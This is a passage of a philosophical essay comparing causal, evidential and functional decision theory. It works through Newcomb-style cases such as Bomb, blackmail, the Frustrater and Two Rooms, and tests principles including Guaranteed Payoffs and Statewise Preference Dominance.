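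The Guaranteed Principle in Spencer's *An argument against causal decision theory* has a similar name but is a different idea. It compares whole decisions, such as which of two rooms to enter, by what they make available.

### Credence just below 1

Causal/Evidential Dominance and Guaranteed Payoffs apply only when an agent is certain of the outcomes, so a credence of 0.999 is not enough. Some Bayesians think nobody should ever be certain of an empirical claim, in which case neither principle would ever apply to a real choice. MacAskill answers that anything in a person's evidence has credence 1, and that a similar principle could use approximate certainty instead.

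Such a principle needs more than a lower threshold. A 99.9% chance of $10 with a 0.1% chance of losing $1,000,000 is worse than a certain $5. The principle must limit how much the unlikely outcomes can matter. Let M and m be the utilities of the best and worst possible outcomes, and suppose each of the four probabilities is at least 1 − ε. Under both CDT and EDT, B is then worth at least (1 − ε)u(y) + εm, and A is worth at most (1 − ε)u(x) + εM. A near-certainty version that both theories satisfy would therefore require the agent to prefer B if

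(1 − ε)[u(y) − u(x)] > ε(M − m)

In Transparent Newcomb, the difference between the two outcomes is $1,000 and the full range is $1,001,000. With probabilities of 0.999, the left side is 999 and the right side is 1,001, so the condition narrowly fails. With probabilities of 0.9999, it holds easily.

An agent who is 99.9% reliable at seeing what is in the box may still fall well short of these probabilities. Suppose the agent's eyes misreport the contents of the large box one time in a thousand, whatever the agent is disposed to do, and the predictor fills the box if they expect the agent to one-box when it looks full. Two-boxers rarely face a full box, so when the box looks full, deciding to two-box is evidence that the agent has misread it:

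P(full | looks full, two-box) = (0.01 × 0.999) / (0.01 × 0.999 + 0.99 × 0.001) ≈ 0.91

P(full | looks full, one-box) ≈ 0.99999

On EDT, one-boxing is then worth about $999,990 and two-boxing about $910,836, so an EDT agent takes one box, while a CDT agent still takes both. The EDT agent goes back to taking both boxes only when the error rate is below about one in 100,000. CDT and EDT therefore agree about near-certain choices only when the agent is much closer to certainty than a credence of 0.999. FDT recommends one-boxing even then, so MacAskill is right that his objection does not depend on absolute certainty.

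### Statewise Preference Dominance

An agent who does not know the state can still ask what they would prefer if they learned it. The statistician Leonard Savage based his "sure-thing principle" of 1954 on this idea. In Savage's example, a businessman considering whether to buy a property thinks the next presidential election is relevant. He would buy if he knew that the Democrat would win, and also if he knew that the Republican would. He concludes that he should buy without waiting for the result.

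*The Sure-Thing Principle* (Pearl, 2016) explains why this reasoning needs a restriction, using an example from Richard Jeffrey, who developed EDT. Suppose the election is for mayor, the Democrat would be a disaster for the city, and buying the property would help the Democrat win. Buying may then be a terrible idea before the election, even though it is a good deal once the winner is known, whoever that is.

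*Statewise Preference Dominance* excludes this case because it applies only when the agent's choice has no causal influence on which state obtains. Suppose exactly one of a set of states obtains, and the choice meets this condition. If the agent would like B at least as much as A after learning which state obtains, whichever it is, and would strictly prefer B for at least one state, the agent should prefer B now. *A Trilemma Regarding Newcomblike Problems* calls this principle "Statewise Dominance".

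CDT satisfies it for the same reason that it satisfies causal statewise dominance. Jeffrey preferred to require that the states be *probabilistically* independent of the acts, and EDT satisfies that version. Pearl considers Jeffrey's restriction excessive because it excludes many ordinary cases. For example, a treatment that helps both men and women should count as helping people in general, even if women seek it more often.

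Causal statewise dominance compares the outcomes of two acts in each state, while Statewise Preference Dominance compares the agent's preferences on learning each state, whatever those preferences are. Suppose an agent would take one box whether they learned that Newcomb's large box was full or that it was empty. If they also take one box without knowing which, they obey Statewise Preference Dominance but violate causal statewise dominance. Gallow, in *The Sure Thing Principle Leads to Instability*, similarly separates two versions of Savage's principle. Under one, the agent may ignore a causally independent state in which they would be indifferent between two acts. Under a weaker one, they may ignore it only if both acts have exactly the same outcome there.

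### From the two principles to two-boxing

Causal/Evidential Dominance and Statewise Preference Dominance together entail causal statewise dominance, provided that each act has nonzero probability whichever state the agent learns. Causal statewise dominance applies when act B has a better outcome than act A in every one of a set of causally independent states.

1. Imagine that the agent learns that a particular state s obtains. Their credence in s is now 1. It would remain 1 on learning which act they choose, and neither act has any causal influence on s.
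2. An act and a state together determine an outcome, so the agent is now certain, both causally and evidentially, of what A and B would each yield.
3. B has the better outcome in s. By Causal/Evidential Dominance, the agent should prefer B on learning s.
4. The same reasoning applies to every state in the set. By Statewise Preference Dominance, the agent should therefore prefer B before learning anything.

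Choosing A would then be irrational, as causal statewise dominance requires. In Newcomb's problem, B is two-boxing. Causal/Evidential Dominance implies that the agent should prefer two-boxing whatever she learns about the large box, so Statewise Preference Dominance implies that she should also prefer it when she doesn't know what the box contains. Anyone who thinks one-boxing is rational must reject one of the two principles.

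The proviso about probability matters in some of the cases that make causal statewise dominance look worst. In Death on Olympus, Death's predictions are perfect, so an agent who learned that Death was in Aleppo would assign zero probability to going anywhere else, and step 2 would fail. Step 2 also fails for the convinced determinist deciding whether to raise an arm. A philosopher can therefore accept both principles and still reject causal statewise dominance in those cases.

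The proof covers the Semi-Frustrater, whose predictor is fallible. Spencer and Wells hold that an agent who knows the actual value of every option should choose the most valuable one, so they are committed to Causal/Evidential Dominance in such choices. But they also think the agent in the Semi-Frustrater should press a button with the left hand, even though the agent would prefer to use the right hand after learning where the money was. They must therefore reject Statewise Preference Dominance, even though they are two-boxers.

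EDT rejects it too. An EDT agent one-boxes in the original Newcomb problem but would two-box on learning the contents of the large box, whatever they were. *Evidential Decision Theory and the Ostrich* (Isaacs and Levinstein 2023) shows how this can lead the agent to avoid information. Experimenters will reveal the contents before the choice unless the agent pays them $1, and the predictor foresees both the payment decision and the final choice. An EDT agent pays, because they expect to two-box if they learn the contents and to one-box if they don't. A defender of EDT can reply that Jeffrey's version of the sure-thing principle is correct, and that it doesn't apply here because the choice is evidence about the contents.

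Under FDT, the proof fails at step 3, because an FDT agent who learns that the large box is full may still leave the $1,000 behind. *A Trilemma Regarding Newcomblike Problems* therefore lists Causal/Evidential Dominance as the principle FDT rejects and Statewise Preference Dominance as one it satisfies. This classification depends on what the predictor considered. If the predictor forecast only what the agent would do without knowing the contents, and a bystander then unexpectedly reveals them, the prediction does not depend on how the agent's procedure responds to the news. An FDT agent would therefore take both boxes whatever the bystander revealed, but would still one-box without the news. Here FDT obeys Causal/Evidential Dominance and violates Statewise Preference Dominance. FDT satisfies Statewise Preference Dominance in Newcomb's problem only if the prediction also covers what the agent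 would do on learning the contents, as it does in Transparent Newcomb.

| | CDT | EDT | FDT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Causal/Evidential Dominance | Yes | Yes | No |
| Statewise Preference Dominance | Yes | No | Yes, if the prediction covers the informed choice |
| Causal statewise dominance | Yes | No | No |
| Choice in Newcomb's problem | Two boxes | One box | One box |

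## The Bomb case and the argument against functional decision theory

MacAskill's objection to FDT is a short argument:

1. A sound decision theory obeys Guaranteed Payoffs, so it never recommends an option to an agent who is certain that another available option would turn out better.
2. In the Bomb case, FDT recommends such an option.
3. Therefore, FDT is not a sound decision theory.

The argument is valid, so a defender of FDT must reject one of the premises. MacAskill uses Bomb to establish the second premise. Bomb also supports the first premise, because it shows how much an agent can lose by violating the principle.

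### Taking the bomb

An agent has to take one of two open boxes. The right-hand box, Right, is empty and costs $100 to take. The left-hand box, Left, contains a live bomb, and an agent who takes it will burn slowly to death. Long ago, a predictor who is now dead ran a simulation of the agent to see which box they would choose. Her rule was to put a bomb in Left if the simulation chose Right, and to leave it empty otherwise. She made a mistake only once in a trillion trillion cases. She left a note saying that she predicted Right and so planted the bomb. The agent is happy, is the last person in the universe, and will never face another predictor, so the choice cannot affect how anyone later treats them.

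CDT and EDT both recommend paying the $100. FDT recommends Left because, if the agent's procedure returned "Left", the simulation would almost certainly have returned "Left" too, so the box would be empty and the agent would save $100.

Suppose the agent considers burning to death as bad as losing D dollars. Before the prediction, the two policies have these expected values:

Always take Left: −10⁻²⁴ × D

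Always take Right: −$100

Left is better unless D is more than $10²⁶, which is roughly a trillion times the yearly output of the world economy. If D is $10 million, the risk in the Left policy has an expected cost of $10⁻¹⁷. An agent who would give up anything to avoid the fire has a D above the threshold, so FDT recommends Right. But this doesn't help a defender of FDT much, because a critic can replace death with a milder harm. In general, if avoiding the harm costs C and the predictor's error rate is ε, FDT accepts any known harm smaller than C/ε. With a 99% accurate predictor and a $100 fee, the limit is $10,000, and it grows without bound as the predictor improves.

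### Repairing the case

The note is a problem because the simulation must see the same note as the agent if it is to respond as she will. The predictor must therefore write the note before knowing what the simulation will choose. *Pragmatic FDT and predictors as game theory*, a July 2026 post on the Alignment Forum, points out that such a note carries no information about the bomb. A commenter on *Critiques of FDT Often Stem From Confusion About Newcomblike Problems*, a LessWrong post from August 2025, adds that an agent could do the opposite of whatever the note predicts. A predictor who always truthfully reported her prediction in the note would then always be wrong about that agent.

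The solution is to have her predict how the agent would respond to learning that there is a bomb in Left. She plants the bomb and leaves the note if the agent would take Right, and otherwise does neither. Elias Schmied's *Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as commitment* (2026) uses this rule in a version called Bomb*, where the boxes are transparent and taking Right covers the agent's living room in glitter that takes hours to clean up, instead of costing $100. *A Trilemma Regarding Newcomblike Problems* uses a stricter rule, under which the predictor plants the bomb if the agent would take Right either on finding a bomb or on finding none. FDT recommends Left under both rules if the agent chooses a whole policy.

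MacAskill stipulates that the agent is certain of the outcomes. That is a lot to stipulate, because the evidence for the bomb must be more reliable than the predictor. Suppose false signs of a bomb appear once in a trillion cases, whatever the agent is disposed to do. Then, for an agent who takes Left,

P(bomb | signs of a bomb, Left) ≈ 10⁻²⁴ / (10⁻²⁴ + 10⁻¹²) ≈ 10⁻¹²

An EDT agent would also take Left on this evidence if D were below about $10¹⁴, because the bomb would almost certainly be a fake. Doubts about the predictor instead favor paying the $100. If there is one chance in a million that she is a fraud who plants bombs by tossing a coin, the Left policy has an expected cost of D/2,000,000, and even FDT recommends paying once D exceeds $200 million. Another commenter on the 2025 post notes that a tiny amount of uncertainty about the set-up makes Left too dangerous. A sensible follower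 of FDT who met a real bomb of this kind would therefore probably pay. But the argument against FDT only requires that it give the wrong answer in the case as stipulated, which a general theory of rational choice should also cover.

### Blackmail, procreation and a severed leg

Schwarz had already given a similar example in 2018. Someone has committed an indiscretion that would ruin them if it became public, and a blackmailer demands a single payment of $1 to keep quiet. The blackmailer is extremely good at predicting who will pay, though not infallible, and the victim is certain that nothing like this will happen again. FDT recommends refusing because people who refuse are seldom blackmailed. Schwarz calls this insane because the victim is already being blackmailed and can no longer choose not to be.

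FDT recommends refusing only if the blackmailer is reliable enough. Suppose the blackmailer has a probability ε of threatening someone who would refuse and 1 − ε of threatening someone who would pay. The expected cost of being someone who refuses is ε times the cost of ruin, and the expected cost of being someone who pays is slightly less than $1. If ruin is as bad as losing $1 million, FDT recommends refusing only when ε is below about one in a million. If the blackmailer is 99% accurate, FDT recommends paying.

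Schwarz's second case, Procreation, has no predictor. A man is deciding whether to have children. He is certain that children would make his life miserable, but he would much prefer a miserable life to never having existed. He has reason to think that his father faced exactly the same choice and followed FDT. If FDT recommended against having children, he might well not exist, so FDT recommends having them.

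Schwarz gives no numbers, but the condition is easy to work out. Let never existing have value 0, the miserable life value m, and the childless life value h. Let q be the probability that the father's choice depended on the same procedure, and assume that if it didn't, he would have had a child anyway.

Have children: m

Do not have children: (1 − q) × h

With m = 60 and h = 100, FDT recommends having children if q is greater than 0.4. The calculation includes the possibility that the man does not exist, even though he knows he exists.

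The pseudonymous blogger Bentham's Bulldog (2026), in *Functional Decision Theory: Not Even Wrong, Also Wrong*, describes a third case. Everyone in the world falls into a deep sleep. A predictor with 99.9% accuracy wakes the agent if and only if he expects them to cut off their own leg, painfully and for no further benefit, thirty years after waking. The agent wakes, and thirty years pass. If waking is worth W and losing the leg costs L, the policies compare as follows:

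Cut off the leg: 0.999 × (W − L)

Keep the leg: 0.001 × W

FDT recommends cutting off the leg unless losing it would cancel out about 99.9% of the value of waking up. Bentham's Bulldog replies that someone who is already awake cannot make their waking up any more likely.

All four cases are strict violations of Causal/Evidential Dominance once we fill in the missing certainties, as long as the agent gives some probability to choosing each option.

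| Case | What FDT recommends | Better option | What the agent must be certain of | How often someone with FDT's policy faces the choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bomb | Take the bomb | Pay $100 | The bomb is real | Once in 10²⁴ cases |
| Blackmail | Refuse and be ruined | Pay $1 | The blackmailer will carry out the threat, and will keep quiet if paid | Very rarely |
| Procreation | Have children | Remain childless | What each life would be worth | Whenever they exist and face the father's choice |
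| Leg-cutting | Cut off the leg | Keep the leg | Nothing else depends on the leg | 999 times in 1,000 |

The last column affects how FDT can be defended. An agent who takes the bomb is in that situation because of a rare error, and their policy has only harmed them. An agent who cuts off the leg is in the normal situation for people with that policy, and would probably never have woken up without the policy. Defenders can therefore reply to Bomb that followers of FDT hardly ever end up there, but this reply is not available in the leg case.

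*A Trilemma Regarding Newcomblike Problems* claims that Bomb only raises the stakes of a question that earlier cases had already posed. That is true of Transparent Newcomb under the either-way rule, where FDT requires an agent who finds the large box empty to leave the $1,000. But the claim overlooks a difference from the usual version, in which the agent gives up $1,000 while seeing a million that the policy helped to obtain. Someone could think it rational to pay for a benefit already received and still refuse the bomb, as Gauthier does.

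### The unlucky gambler

Abram Demski, a decision theorist sympathetic to FDT, gives the most developed reply in comments on *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*. Demski treats FDT as an umbrella term for several theories and defends a more precise relative, updateless decision theory, which chooses the policy with the highest expected utility under the agent's prior probabilities. By this standard, called prior-optimality, the agent in Bomb should take Left, because the problem's description implies odds of a trillion trillion to one that the policy will save $100. Demski compares the critic to a gambler who loses a bet at excellent odds and then complains that it was irrational to make it.

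MacAskill had seen a version of this reply and answered it with an example. Suppose I used to think I preferred avocado to hummus, but after tasting both I know I prefer hummus. The avocado sandwich seems best according to my prior, but I should obviously choose the hummus sandwich.

This objection does not work against prior-optimality, which ranks policies, because a policy can depend on what the agent learns. Suppose the prior gives avocado an 80% chance of being the favourite, and that eating the favourite is worth 1 and eating the other sandwich is worth nothing. "Always choose avocado" then has a prior expected value of 0.8, and "choose whichever I turn out to prefer" has a value of 1. So, as Demski replies, the best policy under the prior is one that has the agent choose hummus if they learn that they prefer it. Updating on evidence and following the best prior policy lead to different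 choices only when something else, such as a predictor, responds to how the agent would act on evidence they may never receive.

The gambling comparison also has a weakness, because a gambler who has lost has nothing left to decide, while the agent in Bomb still has a choice to make, and Guaranteed Payoffs concerns that choice. A better comparison would be a gambler who has lost but can still walk away without paying.

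Another commenter, Vaniver, who worked at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and edited *Cheating Death in Damascus*, describes such a bet. A predictor offers to bet on a fair coin, paying $2 if the agent wins and collecting $1 if the agent loses. An agent who loses can back out, but the predictor pays a winning agent only if they predict that the agent would have paid after losing. An agent who would pay expects to gain 0.5 × $2 − 0.5 × $1 = $0.50, while one who would back out expects nothing. Once the agent has lost, Guaranteed Payoffs requires backing out, but FDT recommends paying.

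This version gives the agent a real choice after the loss and does not rely on an astronomically unlikely event. Many people will also feel somewhat inclined to pay. But the case doesn't establish that paying is rational. A critic can agree that it is useful to be someone who pays and still say that the agent, having lost, does better to keep the dollar.

### How the agent came to be there

Demski also argues that nobody should pose a decision problem without a well-specified way of reliably putting agents into it, which Demski calls the problem's "construction". For Bomb, the construction includes the predictor and her error rate, and it supplies the prior for judging each policy. If MacAskill had said only that Left means burning to death and Right costs $100, FDT would recommend Right. Adding the predictor's history creates a different problem for FDT, but it makes no difference to CDT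 and EDT because the agent already knows what each box will do.

The demand is reasonable as a test of whether a case is coherent, and it shows the problem with MacAskill's note. It is also why the predictor must be fallible, as in Transparent Newcomb. If the predictor were infallible, no agent who would take Left could see the bomb.

But the repaired Bomb passes the test. Its construction puts Left-takers in front of the bomb once in 10²⁴ cases, and it is fair to ask what one of them should do. A causal decision theorist can accept the whole construction, use it to work out what the agent should believe, and then apply CDT to those beliefs. The construction supports prior-optimality only with the further claim that the agent should choose by the probabilities held at the start. Demski illustrates the difference with a one-player game, where FDT requires the strategy with the highest expected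 value at the beginning, while CDT requires each part of the strategy to be best from the point where that part begins. The two sides disagree about which of these requirements a rational agent must meet.

Someone might object that the predictor predicted Right by stipulation, so the FDT agent dies every time. *A Trilemma Regarding Newcomblike Problems* compares this to criticizing a good bet on a coin by stipulating that, unbeknownst to the gambler, the coin will land tails. The comparison rebuts the claim that the agent dies every time, since the stipulation doesn't determine how often followers of FDT meet the bomb. But it doesn't answer MacAskill's argument, because his agent knows about the bomb. If the gambler knew that the coin would land tails, everyone would advise against the bet.

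### Whether the agent might be the simulation

Some defenders deny that the agent is certain of anything important. *Critiques of FDT Often Stem From Confusion About Newcomblike Problems* introduces this reply with a case called Identical Rooms. Omega, a powerful being who is often the predictor in these problems, tosses a fair coin and puts the agent in one of two indistinguishable rooms depending on the result. Taking the box in the room pays $10,000 if the coin landed heads and costs $100 if it landed tails. The agent should take the box, because doing so is worth $4,950 on average. Asking what the agent should do given that the coin landed tails would be a mistake, because the agent cannot know that it did.

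The 2025 post argues that the agent in Bomb is in the same position. The predictor's simulation sees whatever the agent sees, so the agent cannot tell whether they are the real person or the simulation. If they are the simulation, choosing Left harms nobody and saves the real person $100. If they could tell the difference, the simulation would not be running the same decision procedure on the same information, and FDT would have no reason to recommend Left.

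Bentham's Bulldog has two rejoinders. One is that we may stipulate that the simulation is not conscious, so the agent can know from being conscious that they are not the simulation. But an accurate simulation of someone who reasons "I am conscious, so I am real" must go through the same steps and reach the same conclusion, whether or not it is conscious. If the real agent acts on knowledge that comes from their consciousness and that the simulation lacks, the simulation no longer reliably predicts their behaviour. A critic would have to explain how the agent can have that knowledge without using it in a way that makes the prediction unreliable.

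The other rejoinder is that if I am the simulation, I have no selfish reason to care whether somebody else loses $100. Wei Dai, who first proposed updateless decision theory, develops this point in a comment on *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, starting with what the simulation sees. If it sees no bomb, it will take Left, so a real agent who sees a bomb knows that the predictor has made an error and that their response to a bomb did not influence the prediction. In that case, updateless decision theory correctly recommends Right.

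If the simulation does see a bomb, the answer depends on the agent's values. Dai imagines someone who is selfish in an "indexical" way, meaning that they care about *this* individual and not everyone who matches their description. Such a person should take Right, because Left will kill them if they are real, and if they are the simulation, it will end as soon as they choose, so their choice cannot affect what happens to them. Updateless decision theory cannot represent these preferences, because its utility function ranks whole histories of the world without marking anyone in them as "me". In effect, it makes an agent altruistic towards copies. Dai thinks this may be acceptable for an AI, whose designers need not give it selfish values, but is a problem for a theory about humans, who plausibly have them.

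Another commenter replied that even a selfish person would want to commit to Left before opening their eyes. Dai, who originated the updateless approach, agreed but noted that no one had made such a commitment. Without one, Dai could see no way to show that taking Right would be irrational, unless selfish values of this kind are themselves mistaken.

Even if the agent cares about the real person, the simulation reply supports FDT less than its defenders suggest, because Bomb would no longer be a case where FDT disagrees with both CDT and EDT. EDT would also recommend Left, since the real person almost certainly finds no bomb given that the agent takes Left, and almost certainly pays $100 given that the agent takes Right. CDT's advice would depend on what the agent expects to do. An agent who expects to take Right should have a credence of about one half in being real, because the simulation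 and the real person both see a bomb, so CDT recommends Right if D is more than $200. An agent who expects to take Left can be nearly certain of being the simulation, because the simulation always sees a bomb and the real person almost never does, so CDT recommends Left.

The reply also depends on how the predictor works. A commenter on the 2025 post suggests replacing the simulation with a careful analysis of the agent's brain. Then there is no simulation that the agent might be, but FDT still recommends Left because the prediction still depends on the agent's procedure. One could insist that any sufficiently accurate analysis of a conscious mind would itself be conscious, but this is a large claim, and FDT's formula does not depend on it. The simulation reply is compatible with Guaranteed Payoffs because it denies that the agent is certain of the outcomes, but a defender who wants to justify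 Left in every version of Bomb has to reject that principle.

### Whether the stakes distort the judgement

Several defenders of functional decision theory suspect that Bomb is persuasive because it is horrifying. One commenter on MacAskill's essay imagines a button that pays $100 but carries a one in 10²⁴ chance of burning the person who presses it to death. The commenter expects most people to refuse, although people routinely accept far greater risks for far less, for instance by driving to a shop. If so, our intuitions about tiny chances of terrible outcomes are unreliable, and Bomb relies on them. *Pragmatic FDT and predictors as game theory* makes the same complaint about Schwarz's blackmail case. *A Trilemma* adds that a critic of CDT could use the same tactic by offering eternal bliss to one-boxers and a single extra cent to two-boxers.

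The commenter suggests testing this with lower stakes by replacing the bomb with a $1,000 fine. FDT still recommends Left, and the agent who follows it pays $1,000 when they could have paid $100. This sounds less mad than burning to death, so the stakes do affect how strongly people react. But the objection still applies, because the agent knowingly takes the worse of two certain outcomes. The crucial difference between the button case and Bomb is that the person who presses the button does not know that they will burn. Distrust of our intuitions about tiny probabilities is a reason to press the button, and perhaps to adopt the Left policy in advance, but it is less relevant to someone who can see the bomb.

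High stakes also have a legitimate use, because if violating a principle could never cost more than a few dollars, it might not matter much whether a theory satisfied it. Bomb shows that there is no limit to what FDT can require an agent to knowingly give up, if the predictor is accurate enough.

### Acts, policies and the word "rational"

Critics and defenders of functional decision theory agree about nearly every fact in these cases. Both accept that someone who takes Left in front of the bomb will die, that people disposed to take Left almost never face a bomb, and that it would be worth becoming such a person beforehand. The post *Pragmatic FDT* compares Bomb to ransomware. A criminal will encrypt a company's data if he expects it to pay, but not if he expects it to refuse, because a failed attack is expensive. A company that never pays will sometimes lose its data to a criminal who misjudged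 it, but its policy usually prevents attacks. According to *Pragmatic FDT*, critics judge the choice within one possible course of events, while defenders judge the policy as a whole. The post doubts that the word "rational" can settle which of them is right.

The critics evaluate an act using the probabilities the agent has when choosing it. FDT's defenders evaluate a policy instead of an act, and they use the probabilities from before the observation. Their case for taking Left depends on the second difference. If an agent who has seen the bomb uses current probabilities to compare the policies "take Left on seeing a bomb" and "take Right on seeing a bomb", the first leads to certain death and the second costs $100. Only the earlier probabilities favour Left. A defender therefore can't just say that policies matter, but has to explain why an agent should keep choosing by probabilities that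 their evidence has overturned.

One explanation is that policies chosen in this way earn more. Schwarz answers that this depends on who is counted. Among people already facing a blackmailer, those who follow CDT do better than those who follow FDT. FDT does better only if the count includes people who avoided blackmail because of how they would have responded. Procreation complicates even that broader count because, according to Schwarz, FDT agents in that case have much worse lives than CDT agents. A defender could reply that a CDT agent whose father followed FDT benefits from a choice he declines to make himself, and that a fair comparison would include the sons who were never born.

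Bentham's Bulldog points out that one could also construct a world that rewards people for being disposed to two-box. *Why Prefer Any Decision Theory?*, a July 2026 reply, answers that every such world has a mirror image that rewards one-boxers by the same amount. If the two are equally likely, it argues, they cancel out, and decision theories should be compared on "fair" problems, which don't reward or punish agents for the theory they use. FDT does well in many of these. It is questionable whether the two are equally likely, but even if they are, the resulting score measures how well a procedure performs across many problems. A rational algorithm can output an irrational act if, as a commenter on the post observes, CDT is about which act is most rational in a particular situation and FDT is about which algorithm is most rational across all situations.

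Schmied proposes that the two camps stop competing. FDT's defenders could call their subject "commitment theory", the study of what an agent would have wanted to commit to in advance, and decision theory would remain the study of which choices are rational. In Bomb*, the agent's earlier self would have accepted a one in 10²⁴ risk of death to avoid hours of cleaning, so an agent who has made a general commitment to honour such judgements takes the bomb. Schmied calls this loyalty to one's past self and accepts that it is irrational in decision theory's terms. One reader of the post objected that this concedes too much, because "rational" is closely tied to what an agent should do, and nobody has yet ruled out an account on which agents need not force their future selves to be irrational.

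MacAskill's first premise depends on the outcome of this dispute. If "rational" means "best given what the agent now knows", Guaranteed Payoffs is true almost by definition, and Bomb proves that FDT is not a theory of rational acts in that sense. But FDT's defenders can then ask why agents should care about being rational in that sense when another way of choosing would have served them better. If "rational" instead means "what the agent should do, all things considered", Bomb prompts a strong intuition in favour of the premise, but people who think that good policies justify the acts they require will not share it. Schwarz describes a similar disagreement over the $1 blackmail, in which he thinks it insane to refuse, Yudkowsky and Soares think it irrational to pay, and neither side can prove its case from premises the other accepts.

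## Five principles that cannot all be true

A two-boxer can accept both Causal/Evidential Dominance and Statewise Preference Dominance, which together recommend two-boxing. *A Trilemma Regarding Newcomblike Problems* argues that an agent who obeys both will sometimes take $35 when they could have walked into the next room and picked up $40, a consequence two-boxers should find hard to accept. The essay's author writes as Moralla W. Within, whom Reletter's directory entry for the blog *Moral Law Within* describes as a philosophy PhD student.

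The argument combines these two principles with three others:

- *The Guaranteed Principle.* A rational agent prefers a decision containing an option known to yield $n to a decision in which every option yields less than $n.
- *Transitivity.* If an agent prefers B to A and C to B, they prefer C to A.
- *Continuity.* If y is better than x and worse than z, some gamble between x and z is exactly as good as getting y for certain.

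The author assumes Transitivity and Continuity, noting only that Continuity fails for infinite goods such as an eternity in heaven, which play no part in the argument. Of the other three principles, the author says that EDT rejects Statewise Preference Dominance, CDT rejects the Guaranteed Principle, and FDT rejects Causal/Evidential Dominance. The author also says that at most three of the five can be true, but this must be a slip. A contradiction derived from all five shows that at most four are true, and on the author's own account each theory keeps four.

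### The Guaranteed Principle

Spencer introduced the principle in 2021 and applies it to decisions, meaning situations in which an agent has certain options. A decision *guarantees* $n if there is a particular option that the agent knows would yield $n. A decision *forces* $n if the agent knows that every option would yield $n. Spencer holds that a rational agent always strictly prefers a decision that guarantees $n to one that forces a smaller sum.

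His reason is that a rational agent never prefers to have fewer options. If we add options to a decision that forces $40, the larger decision is at least as good as the original, since the agent can ignore the additions. The original is better than a decision that forces $35, so by Transitivity the larger decision is too, whatever the added options are.

This reasoning fails for agents who expect to choose badly. Spencer imagines someone with a lesion that makes them pick one of the worst options whenever they face a certain kind of decision. If the worst option is terrible, they should prefer to receive a smaller sum without having to choose. The principle therefore covers only rational agents who expect to choose rationally. Spencer also assumes that these agents know their values will not change and that they will not lose information.

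The version in *A Trilemma* needs a small correction. Under it, an act guarantees an outcome if the agent will then have a choice that yields it, even if the agent won't know which choice that is. Suppose a room contains two closed boxes, one with $40 and one empty, and the agent cannot tell them apart. Entering the room therefore counts as guaranteeing $40, but it is worth only $20, so a certain $35 is better. Spencer's definition avoids this problem by requiring the agent to know which option yields the outcome.

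### The Frustrater

Spencer and Wells describe the case in which CDT conflicts with this principle. An agent can take either an envelope containing $40 or one of two opaque boxes, A and B, which hold $100 between them. A reliable predictor, the Frustrater, has already distributed the $100. If he expected the agent to take one of the boxes, he put all the money in the other. If he expected the agent to take the envelope, he put $50 in each box.

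| | Predicted A | Predicted B | Predicted envelope |
|---|---|---|---|
| Box A | $0 | $100 | $50 |
| Box B | $100 | $0 | $50 |
| Envelope | $40 | $40 | $40 |

The agent's choice does not move the money, so CDT values each box by the agent's current credences about the prediction. In every column the two boxes add up to $100, and therefore

U(A) + U(B) = $100

At least one box is always worth $50 or more. CDT never recommends the envelope, whatever the agent believes about the prediction.

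Yet people who take a box do badly. Suppose the Frustrater is right with probability r about which box they will take, and expects the other box when he is wrong. They then win $100(1 − r) on average, which is $10 if he is right 90% of the time. The envelope is better whenever r is above 0.6.

Spencer and Wells think that rationality requires taking the envelope. Some causal decision theorists, including Joyce, are not persuaded by such cases. A causal decision theorist can accept or reject the envelope without giving up causal statewise dominance, because neither box beats the envelope in every column. Spencer's later paper tries to resolve this conflict of intuitions by deriving the requirement to take the envelope from a general principle.

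### Two Rooms

In Two Rooms, the agent must choose between Room 1, where she gets $35, and Room 2, where she faces the Frustrater. In Room 2 she can guarantee herself $40 by taking the envelope, so the Guaranteed Principle requires her to prefer Room 2.

Suppose the agent knows that she always follows CDT. She then knows that she would take a box in Room 2 and not the envelope, so for her,

Room 1: $35

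Room 2: $100(1 − r)

Room 2 is worth less than $35 once r exceeds 0.65. She enters Room 1, although she could have had $40 by entering Room 2 and taking the envelope.

The result also holds when the error pattern is less simple. In one of Spencer's examples, the agent has a credence of 0.4 that all the money is in A, 0.4 that it is all in B and 0.2 that the boxes hold $50 each. If one box holds everything, she thinks she has a 20% chance of picking it, so her expected payoff in that case is $20. Room 2 is worth 0.8 × $20 + 0.2 × $50 = $26 overall.

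Spencer thinks this agent sensibly protects herself by choosing the $35 in Room 1, because she knows that she would probably open an empty box. The mistake is her disposition to take a box. If CDT were correct, a perfectly rational agent would have that disposition, but Spencer thinks a rational agent never needs protection from her own future choices.

He does not rest the argument solely on the fact that the agent ends up with less than she could have had. In another of his cases, adapted from Ahmed, a transparent box holds $10 and an opaque box holds either $50 or a debt of $50. A predictor put the $50 there if he expected the agent to take only the opaque box, and the debt if he expected her to take both. After choosing, but before looking inside, she must bet on whether the prediction was right. She can stake $75 to win $25 if it was right, or $25 to win $75 if it was wrong.

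Taking only the opaque box and betting against the predictor yields $25 for certain. But a CDT agent who thinks the $50 and the debt equally likely takes both boxes and then bets on the predictor, which costs her $15 for certain. Spencer finds both choices rational. Her first choice gives her new evidence about the opaque box, so her earlier and later selves value the plans differently, and each does what is best by its own valuation. This defense does not apply to Two Rooms. If the agent thinks each box equally likely to hold the $100, she values the envelope at $40 and either box at $50, both before and after entering. Her earlier and later selves agree that every plan involving Room 2 is better than $35.

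### Moving the prediction

In Spencer's version, the Frustrater predicted yesterday what the agent would do if she entered Room 2. The money is already in place before she enters, and entering doesn't move it. Spencer's figure for Room 2 relies on the agent probably taking B if the $100 is in A. Whether CDT should count this correlation depends on how it handles the agent's own future choices.

Some versions of CDT evaluate an act by *imaging*, which moves the agent's credence from each possible world where she does not perform the act to the most similar worlds where she does. Consider a world in which she enters Room 1. To evaluate Room 2, she keeps the money where it is and imagines herself entering, but which box does she then take? An editor suggested to Spencer that one could divide the credence equally between the boxes. Room 2 would be worth $50 in such a world. In a world where she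 was going to enter Room 2 anyway, it is worth almost nothing if the Frustrater is almost perfect. With c as her credence that she will enter Room 2, its overall value is about

$50(1 − c)

This is more than $35 if c is below 0.3, so CDT can recommend Room 2 after all. Spencer replies that an agent with c equal to 0.3 would be indifferent between the rooms, which still violates the Guaranteed Principle. But indifference is a weaker result than a preference for Room 1.

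*A Trilemma* has the Frustrater wait until the agent is inside Room 2 before making the prediction. *An Opinionated Introduction to Newcombology*, by the same author, explains that CDT's choice of Room 1 seemed debatable when the prediction came earlier, and credits a reader, Hein de Haan, with raising the matter. With the later timing, entering Room 2 causes the Frustrater to make a prediction and hide the money accordingly, so the chance of ending up with an empty box is a causal consequence of entering. He still finishes before the agent picks a box, so CDT's reasoning inside the room stays the same.

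### The proof

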